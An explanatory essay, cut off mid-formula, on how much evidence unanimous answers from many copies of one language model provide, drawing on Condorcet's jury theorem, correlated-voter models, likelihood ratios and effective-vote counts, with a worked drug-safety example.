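# How much agreement among copies of one language model counts as evidence

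## What is being asked when a thousand copies agree?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. One model can run many times at once, and companies now build systems in which many copies work on the same question and then pool their answers. People tend to treat agreement among the copies like agreement among witnesses or experts, trusting a conclusion more when more of them agree. Probability theorists and philosophers studied how far agreement supports a conclusion, for juries and for human testimony, long before language models existed. More recently, researchers have measured how often repeated answers from one model are wrong together.

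Suppose a hospital pharmacist wants to know whether two drugs are safe to give together. She asks a thousand AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps, to each answer yes or no. All the agents run on the same model, and they all answer yes. The pharmacist wants to know how much more she has learned than if she had asked only one.

### What the thousand agents share

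A model's weights are the trained numbers that determine how it responds to text. A copy is one running instance of the model. Each copy has its own conversation and its own prompt, which is the text that a user or another program gives it to respond to, but all copies have the same weights, and prompting does not change them. So if the pharmacist sends the same prompt to all thousand agents, only chance can make their answers differ.

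Given some text, a language model's weights determine a probability for every possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words, "all" (44%), "the" (33%), "your" (15%) and "that" (8%). The program running the model picks a word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and picks again. An answer produced this way is a sample, and a second run from the same prompt may give a different one. A model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to a fixed prompt.

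A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. The program divides the model's raw scores for the words by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gap in probability between likely and unlikely words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the 44% probability of "all" rises to 59% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 95% at 0.1. In the limit of zero, the program always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt always produces the same text.

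The temperature setting alone can change how many agents agree. Suppose the drug question takes a one-word answer, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At temperature 1, the agents would split at roughly 600 to 400. At 0.1, about 983 would answer yes, and at zero all thousand would. The pharmacist could get a unanimous vote by lowering the temperature, without learning anything new about the drugs. In practice, agents usually write out some reasoning before they answer, so chance enters at many points and the split would not follow this arithmetic exactly. Suppose instead that she uses an ordinary temperature, at which the answers could have varied, and all thousand agents still say yes.

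### Evidence and odds

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on two probabilities: how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives, connects the two:

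odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the pharmacist initially thinks the drugs are as likely to be safe together as not, which is odds of 1 to 1, and knows from past use that the model answers yes for 80% of safe combinations and 20% of dangerous ones. A single yes then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, and raises her odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If she had started at odds of 1 to 9, the same yes would still have a likelihood ratio of 4, but it would raise her odds only to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

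Each of the other 999 answers multiplies the likelihood ratio by another 4 only if, once the truth about the drugs is fixed, learning one agent's answer doesn't change the probabilities of the next agent's answer. If that held, the thousand answers together would give a likelihood ratio of about 10^602, which would overwhelm any doubt she could reasonably have had. (Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument for trusting large majorities, relies on the same kind of independence.) Copies of one model can easily violate this condition, because if training left a mistake about these drugs in the weights, every copy has it.

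Suppose we change the example so that the model has a settled answer about each pair of drugs, right or wrong, and gives it 999 times in 1,000. The settled answer is yes for 80% of safe combinations and 20% of dangerous ones. When the settled answer is yes, the probability that all thousand copies say yes is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The probability of a thousand yeses is therefore 0.8 × 37%, about 29%, if the drugs are safe, and 0.2 × 37%, about 7%, if they are dangerous. The 37% cancels, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A single yes from the same model has a likelihood ratio of 3.99, so the other 999 answers give the pharmacist almost no additional evidence that the drugs are safe.

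Real models are less rigid than this on some questions, and where their answers vary, a unanimous vote can be noticeably stronger evidence than a single answer. The evidence from a real thousand copies lies somewhere between the extremes of this example and the figure of 10^602. Estimating its strength requires both a model of how the copies' errors are correlated and some measurements.

### Truth, disposition and interaction

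So far the two hypotheses have been that the drugs are safe together and that they are not. But a likelihood ratio can compare any two hypotheses, and other people at the hospital might use the same thousand answers for other purposes.

An engineer who maintains the system may want to know the model's disposition, meaning how reliably it answers yes to this prompt. The answers did little for the pharmacist, but they count separately for the engineer because each run samples independently from the same answer distribution. She might compare the hypothesis that the model says yes 99.9% of the time with the hypothesis that it does so 99% of the time. One yes hardly distinguishes them, with a likelihood ratio of 1.01. A thousand yeses in a row have a probability of about 37% on the first hypothesis and 0.004% on the second, for a likelihood ratio of roughly 8,500, which is close to decisive evidence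 for the first.

She could probably have stopped much sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt by running the prompt many times, and reports that the estimates settle after about 20 to 50 samples, with diminishing returns beyond that. At the usual 95% confidence level, fifty unanimous samples are still compatible with a model that would answer "no" up to about 6% of the time. After a thousand, that limit falls to 0.3%. Whether the extra samples are worth running depends on how bad a rare "no" would be.

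What she learns also depends on the prompt she used. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which measures models' attitudes to risk, distinguishes sampling stability, where a model gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, from perturbation stability, where its preference stays the same when the way of eliciting it changes. The benchmark collects 50 responses at each of eleven sure amounts, which the model can take or decline, and estimates the amount at which it would take the sure option half the time. When all 50 responses agree, the method moves the observed fraction slightly towards 50%, because a unanimous sample would otherwise imply no uncertainty. But repeating one prompt a thousand times tests only sampling stability. A model that always says yes to "Are these drugs safe together?" might also say yes to "Is there a danger in combining these drugs?", and repeating the first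 question would not reveal that.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps distinguish disposition from truth. Someone draws 1,000 balls from an urn of 10,000, putting each ball back, and gets 750 red and 250 black. With no other evidence, it is reasonable to put the probability of red on the next draw at 75%. Suppose a colleague of the pharmacist filled the urn according to her own opinion of the two drugs, mostly red if she thought them safe. A thousand draws would leave little doubt about her opinion, but they would be evidence about the drugs only to the extent that her opinion is. Samples from a language model work in much the same way. They are evidence about the drugs only through the model's answer distribution, and drawing more of them only makes that distribution clearer.

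If the agents could read one another's messages before answering, someone who studies groups of agents might also ask whether the group produced its view by interacting or each agent already held it. The final count may not help answer this. If every copy would have said yes on its own, a thousand yeses are about equally likely with or without discussion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If copies that answer alone say yes only 60% of the time, the chance of a unanimous thousand without any contact is below one in 10^221, so something must have made the answers agree. Discussion would be the most obvious explanation, although a lower temperature or a leading prompt would have to be ruled out. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the agents would have said separately, which the tally alone does not include.

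*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes two ways agents can reach a mistaken consensus. In the structural pathway, agents make the same errors because they share a base model, training or prompting. In the dynamic pathway, they shift towards whatever the others appear to believe. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) makes a related point with a panel of physicians who end up agreeing. They may all have known the answer, all had the same misconception, or argued until one of them found the deciding evidence. The vote is identical in each case, so a reader can tell them apart only from the record of the discussion.

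### The morning paper

Ludwig Wittgenstein described the pharmacist's temptation in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He considers a dictionary that exists only in someone's imagination and asks whether looking a word up in it could justify a translation. An imagined opponent replies that people do check one memory against another. For example, someone unsure when a train leaves might recall how the page of the timetable looked. Wittgenstein answers that the remembered page cannot confirm the remembered time if nothing can test whether the memory of the page is itself correct. He compares checking the time this way to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that its report is true.

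The joke relies on the principle that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", in G. E. M. Anscombe's translation of *Philosophical Investigations*. The revised English edition has "an independent authority", and the German is *eine unabhängige Stelle*, literally "an independent place". Wittgenstein was asking whether a person could give words a meaning that only that person could check. He was not proposing a theory of testimony, but the principle applies fairly well to the thousand agents.

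The comparison holds even for a careful newspaper. A single copy is good evidence for what it reports, and a yes from a well-tested model may be good evidence about the drugs. Buying more copies does not improve that evidence, except that a second copy guards against a misprint in the first, much as a second sample guards against an unlucky random choice of words. For a reader in the engineer's position, who only wants to establish what the paper printed that morning, a stack of matching copies is about as good as evidence gets.

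### Agreement as a check in working systems

Developers now routinely design systems that collect repeated answers. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes "voting" as running the same task several times to get diverse outputs, and recommends running work in parallel when several attempts or perspectives would give higher confidence. Its examples are reviewing code for security flaws and deciding whether content is inappropriate. In both, the prompts vary, so the attempts differ by more than chance. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also lists voting, with several agents analysing the same content, and suggests a majority vote as one way to combine their assessments. Reid and colleagues point out that such designs assume an output is more likely to be correct if several agents agree on it, and warn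 that this assumption can fail when the agents share a model.

Agreement carries some information about correctness. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a model is more often right on questions where its samples agree more. Agreement scored between 0.61 and 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. They call it "graded evidence, not certification", which seems about right for scores in that range.

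The problem is worst when the vote is unanimous, because the degree of agreement can no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues examined a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers from one model. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds. If they all agree at the outset, it stops without consulting any outside evidence. With Qwen3-8B, the small open model used in the main tests, the first vote was unanimous on 746 questions from the MedQA benchmark, 59% of the total, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The odds that a unanimous answer was right were still about 6.5 to 1, which a clinician might find useful. But if eight independent experts each had a 70% chance of being right on every question, we would expect fewer than one wrong answer in 746 unanimous votes.

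## When does agreement among many voters make an answer more likely to be right?

Eight independent experts would rarely all give the same wrong answer, because nothing would make their mistakes coincide. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, turned this idea into a theorem that gives conditions under which a large majority is almost certain to be right. Much of the later work on the theorem deals with cases where something does make voters' mistakes coincide.

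### Condorcet's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* presents Condorcet's jury theorem for a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises. The independence premise is that learning whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. (Many later versions require this only once the true answer is fixed.) The competence premise is that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is more than one half. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 1 as the group grows, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties.

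For voters who are each right 60% of the time, the binomial distribution gives these figures:

| Number of voters | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% |
| 1,001 | 99.999999992% |

A group of 1,001 would be wrong about once in 12 billion votes. Voters who are barely better than chance do almost as well in large enough numbers. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) puts the accuracy of a majority vote among 100,000 voters, each right 51% of the time, at about 0.99999999987.

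The proof that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 treats each vote as a coin toss that lands on the right answer with probability p. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of correct votes approaches p as the number of voters grows. Since p is above one half, a fraction close enough to p is a majority. How fast the probability approaches 1 depends on how widely the fraction varies around p. With n voters, the fraction's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 60%, this is about 15 percentage points for 11 voters, 5 for 101 and 1.5 for 1,001. The majority is wrong only when the fraction falls at least ten points below 60%, which happens often with 11 voters but requires a deviation of more than six standard deviations with 1,001.

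A different argument shows that every increase in size helps. Two extra voters change the outcome only if the majority led by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. They can then correct a wrong majority or overturn a right one, and a correction is more likely by a ratio of p to 1 − p.

If p is below one half, the coin argument runs in reverse and a large majority is almost certain to be wrong.

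The theorem is about majorities, and under its premises large groups are rarely unanimous. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet in about 61% of votes at least two advisers are on each side. A thousand independent experts who were each right 99% of the time would all be right on only about one question in 23,000. So the pharmacist's thousand yeses would be surprising even from a thousand excellent independent experts.

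### Voters who never communicate

Voters' errors may not be independent even when a secret ballot stops them from influencing one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks many economists in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent and prevents them from communicating. The economists read the same published figures, so if those figures make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will answer wrongly. They also rely on the same theoretical assumptions, such as how closely the prices of certain credit derivatives move together. Weather that gives people headaches could also make many of them reason badly on the same day.

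Each of these is a common cause of the votes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that correlated events that don't influence one another have common causes, and that the correlation disappears once we hold those causes fixed. The correlation among voters is usually positive. Learning that one economist was wrong makes it more likely that the figures were misleading, and so that the next economist was wrong too.

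One way to restore independence is to hold all the common causes fixed, here the figures, the theories and the weather. The remaining errors then come from private sources, such as an argument at home, and we can treat them as independent. But the competence premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, must then hold for these particular figures, even when they are misleading. An economist who is right about most recessions may well be more likely to be wrong than right about this one.

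Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no notion of probability justifies both of the theorem's premises, competence and independence, at once. If we hold only a few facts fixed, competence is plausible because people are right more often than not across a broad range of questions, but independence fails because the common causes of their votes can vary. If we hold more facts fixed, the votes can be independent, but most people will be misled in some of the resulting situations.

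A large group can be less accurate than one person when its members are more often wrong than right on some problems. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy, and each economist gets those right 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each economist gets those right 49% of the time. A single economist is therefore right on 74% of problems overall. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones. The majority's overall accuracy is about 63% with 1,001 economists and 51% with 10,001, and it falls towards 50%.

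### One body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, apply this reasoning to a courtroom. If each juror had viewed the crime scene from a different angle and found a separate clue, every extra juror would bring new evidence, and Condorcet's independence premise might hold. Real jurors all hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, and the law forbids them to use anything else. The causes of their votes therefore form a chain:

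world → evidence → votes

The world here is the defendant's guilt or innocence, which affects the votes only through the evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent, because jurors then differ only in how they interpret it. For example, one juror may see the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, and another may see it as a sign of guilt.

Dietrich and List also define an ideal interpretation, the verdict that the best possible reader of the evidence would reach without knowing the truth. Evidence is misleading if even this reader would get the verdict wrong, as might happen if the wind carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Competence now means that, whatever the evidence, each juror has a better than even chance of voting as the ideal reader would.

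Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The proof reuses the coin argument one step down the chain:

1. Fix the evidence. The votes are now independent, and each matches the ideal interpretation with a probability above one half.
2. By the law of large numbers, the probability that the majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches 1.
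3. This holds for every possible body of evidence, so it also holds on average over all of them.
4. In the limit, then, the majority is right exactly when the ideal interpretation is right.

Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases and each juror matches the ideal interpretation 60% of the time. A single juror is right 58% of the time, including the 4% of cases in which the juror misreads misleading evidence and so reaches the right answer. With 11 jurors, the majority is right about 70% of the time; with 101, about 88%; and with 1,001, almost exactly 90%, so further jurors add practically nothing. Adding jurors corrects for their individual errors of interpretation, but a large majority is still almost always wrong in the 10% of cases where the evidence is misleading.

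This also limits how sure a court can be. If the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and the odds of guilt are even beforehand, a unanimous guilty verdict can never raise the probability of guilt above 90%. If conviction requires 95%, no vote can meet that standard, however large the jury. Dietrich and List also show that in a very large jury, a unanimous vote for guilt supports guilt no more strongly than a vote of close to 60%, the share expected when the evidence points to guilt. The vote can only reveal which way the evidence points, and either result leaves almost no doubt about that.

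### Larger groups are better but still fallible

Dietrich and Spiekermann generalise the argument from shared evidence to all common causes. They define a problem as the true answer plus every circumstance that influences more than one voter, and assume that votes are independent given the problem. A voter's competence then varies from problem to problem. A problem is easy if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and difficult if each is more likely to be wrong.

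They replace Condorcet's competence premise with a weaker one, that competence tends to exceed one half. Problems on which voters are right 60% of the time must be at least as common as problems on which they are right 40% of the time, and likewise for 51% and 49% and every other such pair. Two conclusions follow. Larger groups are at least as likely to be right as smaller ones, and usually more likely. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches

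P(the problem is easy) + ½ × P(voters are at exactly 50% on the problem).

If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, a very large group is right 80% of the time.

Adding voters raises a group's accuracy on problems that each voter has a 60% chance of getting right, and lowers it by the same amount on problems at 40%. A larger group is therefore still more accurate overall if the problems at 60% are more common. The economists in the earlier example did not meet this condition, because half of their problems were at 49% and none were at 51%.

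In one distribution from Dietrich and Spiekermann's paper, voters are always right on 10% of problems, right 80% of the time on another 20%, and right 60% of the time on 35%. They are right 40% of the time on 20% of problems, 20% of the time on 10%, and never on the last 5%. Across all the problems, a single voter is right 57% of the time, a majority of eleven voters is right about 61% of the time, and a majority of any number of voters is right no more than 65% of the time.

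The theorem also changes what is worth doing to improve a group's decisions. Under Condorcet's premises, a big enough electorate is practically infallible, so educating the voters hardly matters. But if the share of easy problems limits how accurate a group can be, raising that limit means making difficult problems easier, perhaps through education or through discussion that helps voters judge better.

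### Dependence that only slows the vote down

Earlier models of dependent voting often gave more hopeful results. In one that Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise uses their own judgment. Suppose the leader and the voters are all right 60% of the time, and each voter copies the leader 10% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is still right with probability 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. This is more than half, so the majority in a large enough group will almost certainly still be right. With 1,001 voters, the majority is wrong about once in 450 votes. That is far worse than once in 12 billion, the rate for independent voters, but the majority's accuracy still approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

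This conclusion holds only if the leader's influence is small. If each voter copies the leader 20% of the time, a voter is right only 48% of the time when the leader is wrong. The majority of a very large group is then almost always wrong when the leader is wrong, and its accuracy approaches 60%, the same as one voter's. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a general threshold for the leader's influence, which is one sixth in this example. It also shows that when the leader and voters are equally competent, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of copying. The threshold therefore corresponds to a correlation of less than 3%, which most people would probably consider negligible.

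Other models describe dependence directly through the correlations between pairs of voters. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's limit survives if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes vary together, is small enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends this to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance becomes small as the population grows. The reason is visible in the coin argument. With correlated votes, the variance of the fraction who are right is

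p(1−p)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance between two voters).

The independent part of the variance shrinks as voters join. If the covariance between voters also shrinks, the fraction still settles at p. This could happen in a society where people discuss politics with only a few acquaintances, because most pairs of voters would have little influence on each other. But a cause that affects everyone gives each new voter the same covariance with all the others, so the covariance term does not shrink as the group grows.

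Condorcet's limit fails in some of the older models. Pivato notes that it fails in the Pólya urn, a simple model of contagious opinion in which each vote makes further votes of the same kind more likely, although the group is still more reliable than an individual. Kaniovski (2008) found that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make it less reliable up to a certain size and more reliable after that.

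Dietrich and List say their result differs from the more hopeful ones because the votes have a different causal structure. In the opinion-leader model and in Ladha's, something extra influences the voters, but they still have their own access to the facts. If enough of that access remains, a large vote can recover the truth. In a courtroom, jurors have no separate access, because everything they know about the crime comes through the shared evidence.

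### The chain for copies

Copies of one language model are in a position more like that of the courtroom jurors. If they answer from what they learned in training, the causes of their answers form a longer chain:

world → training data → weights → samples

People write about the world, and developers train a model on that text, which produces the weights. The copies answer using these weights and the same prompt, so a misleading document in the prompt reaches all of them. The weights and the prompt are a sample's only connections to the truth. A copy that ran its own test on the drugs would have a separate connection.

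Separate draws are independent once the weights and the prompt are fixed. Sasahara and colleagues point out that if repeated samples come from a fixed answer distribution, the binomial formulas describe them exactly. The formulas can fail if the operator changes the prompt, the model version or the way the system serves requests between samples. But copies that are independent given the weights may be almost perfectly correlated given only the truth about the drugs.

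Dietrich and List's theorem is about juries, but it can be applied to copies of a language model by replacing the evidence with the weights and prompt, and the ideal interpretation with the model's modal answer, the one it gives most often to that prompt. The same proof then applies. With the weights and prompt fixed, the samples are independent, so by the law of large numbers a large vote returns the modal answer. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the vote is right therefore converges to the probability that the modal answer is right.

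For jurors, the competence condition is a real assumption that each is more likely than not to interpret the evidence well. Under this substitution, for copies answering a yes-or-no question, it requires only that each sample be more likely than not to give the modal answer. This is true by definition unless the two answers are equally likely, so it would hold even for a model that had learned nothing about drugs. The theorem therefore guarantees that a large vote will find the modal answer, but it implies nothing about whether that answer is good.

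Copies of a model share both the evidence and the way they interpret it, so the limit on their accuracy can be lower than the limit for Dietrich and List's jury. Suppose again that the available evidence points the right way on 90% of questions. A human juror and a model each match the ideal interpretation on 85% of questions, whichever way the evidence points, so either alone is right 78% of the time. If the jurors' misreadings are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 90% as the jury grows. If the model interprets the evidence on each question the same way every time, its copies all repeat the same misreadings, and the majority of a thousand copies is still right 78% of the time. The limit for copies could exceed 90% only if the model's misreadings fell mostly on questions where the evidence was misleading, and there is no reason to expect that.

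Mathematics separates errors caused by a misleading question from errors in reasoning quite well, because a correctly stated problem cannot mislead someone who reasons perfectly. A perfect reasoner would therefore be right 100% of the time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. With 50 samples per problem, the majority answer was right 77.7% of the time. Fifty samples may be too few to settle every close vote, but most of the remaining errors presumably come from the model's own reasoning.

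Voting still clearly improved on the 63.3% that the model scored when it always chose the most likely next word. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, voting raised the score from 66.6% to 92.1%. On ROCStories, a test based on short everyday stories, the score barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.3%.

Voting can help this much because the right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong answer, which doesn't take a majority when there are many possible answers. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong ones, each sample is probably wrong but a large vote is almost certainly right. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a large vote is almost certainly wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to prove that when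 a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right one falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

More varied samples do not by themselves make a vote more accurate. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting with methods that succeed if any one sample is right, which require some way of recognising a right answer. Variety helps those methods by giving them more chances, but it helps a vote only if it makes the right answer more common than any other answer. *Best-of-∞* (2025) defines its target as the result of a vote over infinitely many samples, which is still the model's most common answer, and saves computation by using an adaptive rule to approximate that result with a limited number of samples.

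*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the limit that majority-vote accuracy approaches on a set of yes-or-no questions as the number of calls to one model grows. The limit is the share of questions on which a single call is right more than half the time, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time. This has the same form as Dietrich and Spiekermann's limit. Models with similar single-call accuracy can have very different limits. Suppose a model is always right on 40% of questions, always wrong on 20%, and right just over half the time on the other 40%. A single call is right about 60% of the time, and a very large vote is right 80% of the time. If the model were instead right just under half the time on that last group, a single call would still be right about 60% of the time, but a very large vote would be right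 only 40% of the time. Asking every question twice would hardly distinguish the two models, because both calls would be right on about half of the questions in each case.

Sasahara and colleagues note that a model that is right 70% of the time on a question produces the same distribution of splits as one that is right 30% of the time. So if the votes split 700 to 300, we still need to know how the model has done on similar questions to judge whether the preferred answer is likely to be right.

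## How much do a thousand agreeing copies add to one answer?

After a single yes, the pharmacist can already think it likely that yes is the model's most common answer. The other 999 yeses only make her almost certain of it. We can calculate how much that added certainty is worth using just two probabilities.

### The two-level model

For a yes-or-no question, let c be the probability that the modal answer (the one the model gives most often) is right, and r the probability that any one sample gives the modal answer, which must be more than one half. This calculation assumes that c is the same whether the drugs are safe or dangerous, and that samples are independent once the modal answer is fixed. The values used here, c = 0.8 and r = 0.9, are purely illustrative.

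If the drugs are safe, a copy can say yes in two ways. Either the modal answer is right and the copy gives it (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or the modal answer is wrong and the copy gives the other answer (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). The probability of a yes is 74%. If the drugs are dangerous, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. One yes has a likelihood ratio of 74/26, or about 2.85.

For n copies to agree, they must either all give the modal answer or all depart from it, so r and 1 − r now appear to the power n:

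likelihood ratio = [c·rⁿ + (1−c)·(1−r)ⁿ] / [(1−c)·rⁿ + c·(1−r)ⁿ]

As n grows, (1−r)ⁿ becomes negligible compared with rⁿ. The ratio is then approximately c·rⁿ divided by (1−c)·rⁿ. The rⁿ cancels, so the ratio approaches c/(1−c), which is 4 in this example.

| Unanimous yeses | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drugs are safe, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 74% |
| 2 | 3.82 | 79.3% |
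| 3 | 3.98 | 79.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 80% |

Most of the benefit of asking more copies comes from the second one, which guards against the 10% chance that the first copy departed from the modal answer. After the third copy, almost none of that risk is left. There is still a 20% chance that the modal answer is wrong, and asking more copies can't reduce it.

If the thousand answers were independent, the likelihood ratio would instead be 2.85 to the power of 1,000, or about 10^454.

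With r at 0.9, a thousand copies would almost never be unanimous and would usually split about 900 to 100. The dissent hardly affects the evidence, because in this model each no cancels one yes, and the likelihood ratio depends only on the margin. A vote of 900 to 100 gives the same ratio as 800 unanimous answers, and a lead of three votes already gives 3.98. But if the pharmacist did see a thousand yeses and no noes, she should conclude that r on this question is much closer to 1 than 0.9 is. Whether c is still 0.8 on questions of that kind is a separate and important question.

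It seems fair to assume that samples are independent once the question is fixed, if the copies receive the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on runs in which the vote picked a wrong answer. They used a model's other runs to estimate how often it gives each answer to a question, simulated independent draws with those probabilities, and checked whether the simulated samples agreed as strongly as the real ones. For five open models, each run four times per question with 32 samples a run, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

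With fixed answer probabilities, the simulation by Zhang and colleagues reproduced 81–93% of the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers. The remaining agreement may reflect differences between prompts, because the GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people who each wrote their own. When Zhang and colleagues let the answer probabilities vary from run to run, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the models had shown.

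### Counting effective votes

A pollster learns less from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to answer alike. Survey statisticians have long accounted for this by calculating how many independent answers would have an average that varies as much as the average of the correlated answers. When the answers are votes, this number is the effective number of votes.

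Let s be the probability that a single vote is right and ρ the correlation between any two votes. The share of n votes that are right then has variance

s(1−s) × [1 + (n−1)ρ] / n.

For m independent votes, the variance would be s(1−s)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and stops there. If the correlation is 0.1, no number of votes is worth more than ten.

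In the two-level example, two samples share only the question, so their covariance is the variance of the model's accuracy across questions. That accuracy is 90% where the modal answer is right and 10% where it is wrong, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1)², or 0.1024. Dividing by s(1−s), here 0.74 × 0.26, gives ρ = 0.53. Ten votes then count as 1.73 independent votes, and a thousand count as 1.88.

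Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found correlations of about this size, from 0.41 to 0.61, in public records of two Llama 3 models answering each problem in a mathematics set 10,000 times. The 10,000 answers to a problem therefore counted as roughly two independent ones. Adding problems would improve an estimate of a model's mathematical ability more than collecting further answers to the same problems.

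These correlations come almost entirely from differences in difficulty between problems. In another set of records, with five separate sessions of 256 samples per problem, Bay and Yearick found a remaining correlation of only 0.0007 when the problem was held fixed. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses the same formula but treats separately drawn samples as uncorrelated, so a thousand of them count as a thousand. Both ways of counting are legitimate. A thousand samples count as a thousand votes for the engineer who wants to know how the model responds to one prompt, but as 1.88 votes for the pharmacist who wants to know about the drugs.

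Bertalanič and Fortuna also show that the ceiling depends on the correlation staying constant as the group grows. If the correlation falls as members join, the effective number can keep rising. The ceiling still applies to copies of the same model, because adding another copy doesn't change the correlation between the existing ones.

### Why 1.88 votes are not 1.88 answers' worth of evidence

One yes has a likelihood ratio of 2.85, and a thousand agreeing answers together have a likelihood ratio of 4. Measured by the evidence they provide, the thousand answers are therefore worth log 4 / log 2.85, or about 1.33 single answers. Putting the effective number, 1.88, into the formula for independent votes overstates the combined ratio, giving 2.85^1.88, or about 7.1.

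The two figures differ because the effective number matches a variance, whereas a likelihood ratio depends on how probable one particular result is under each hypothesis. In some problems the two coincide. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that many dependent sources, each estimating a quantity with some error, can be equivalent to a small number of independent ones. They paid particular attention to normally distributed errors. If such errors have equal variances and equal correlations, the variance of the average determines its whole distribution, so the effective number does measure the evidence.

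For yes-or-no votes, however, the voters' accuracy and the correlations between pairs of them don't determine how probable each pattern of votes is, as Kaniovski (2008) points out in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. He constructs a family of juries in which correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. Zhang (2026), who counts three different trading models as 1.03 effective voters in *Unanimously Bullish*, notes that the problem already arises with three voters, because pairwise figures don't determine how often all three are right together.

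The likelihood ratio also depends on how the model's accuracy varies across questions. In the example, accuracy was either 90% or 10% on every question, and a thousand unanimous yeses had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose accuracy instead varies smoothly between 0 and 1, following a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for probabilities). If a single answer is still right 74% of the time and the correlation is still 0.53, a thousand votes still count as 1.88 independent votes, but the likelihood ratio for a thousand unanimous yeses is about 53.

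### When accuracy varies between questions

Let x be the probability that a sample is right on a given question. The strength of a unanimous vote depends on the whole distribution of x across questions. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if the order of the answers carries no information and one could always draw more, the answers behave as if chance first picked a value of x and then drew each answer independently with that accuracy. Braha and de Aguiar (2026) report in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* that Ladha applied the theorem to juries in 1993 and found that a majority can still do better than one voter under broad conditions, although its advantage shrinks as the votes become more correlated.

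If the distribution of x is the same for safe and dangerous combinations, the likelihood ratio for n unanimous yeses is

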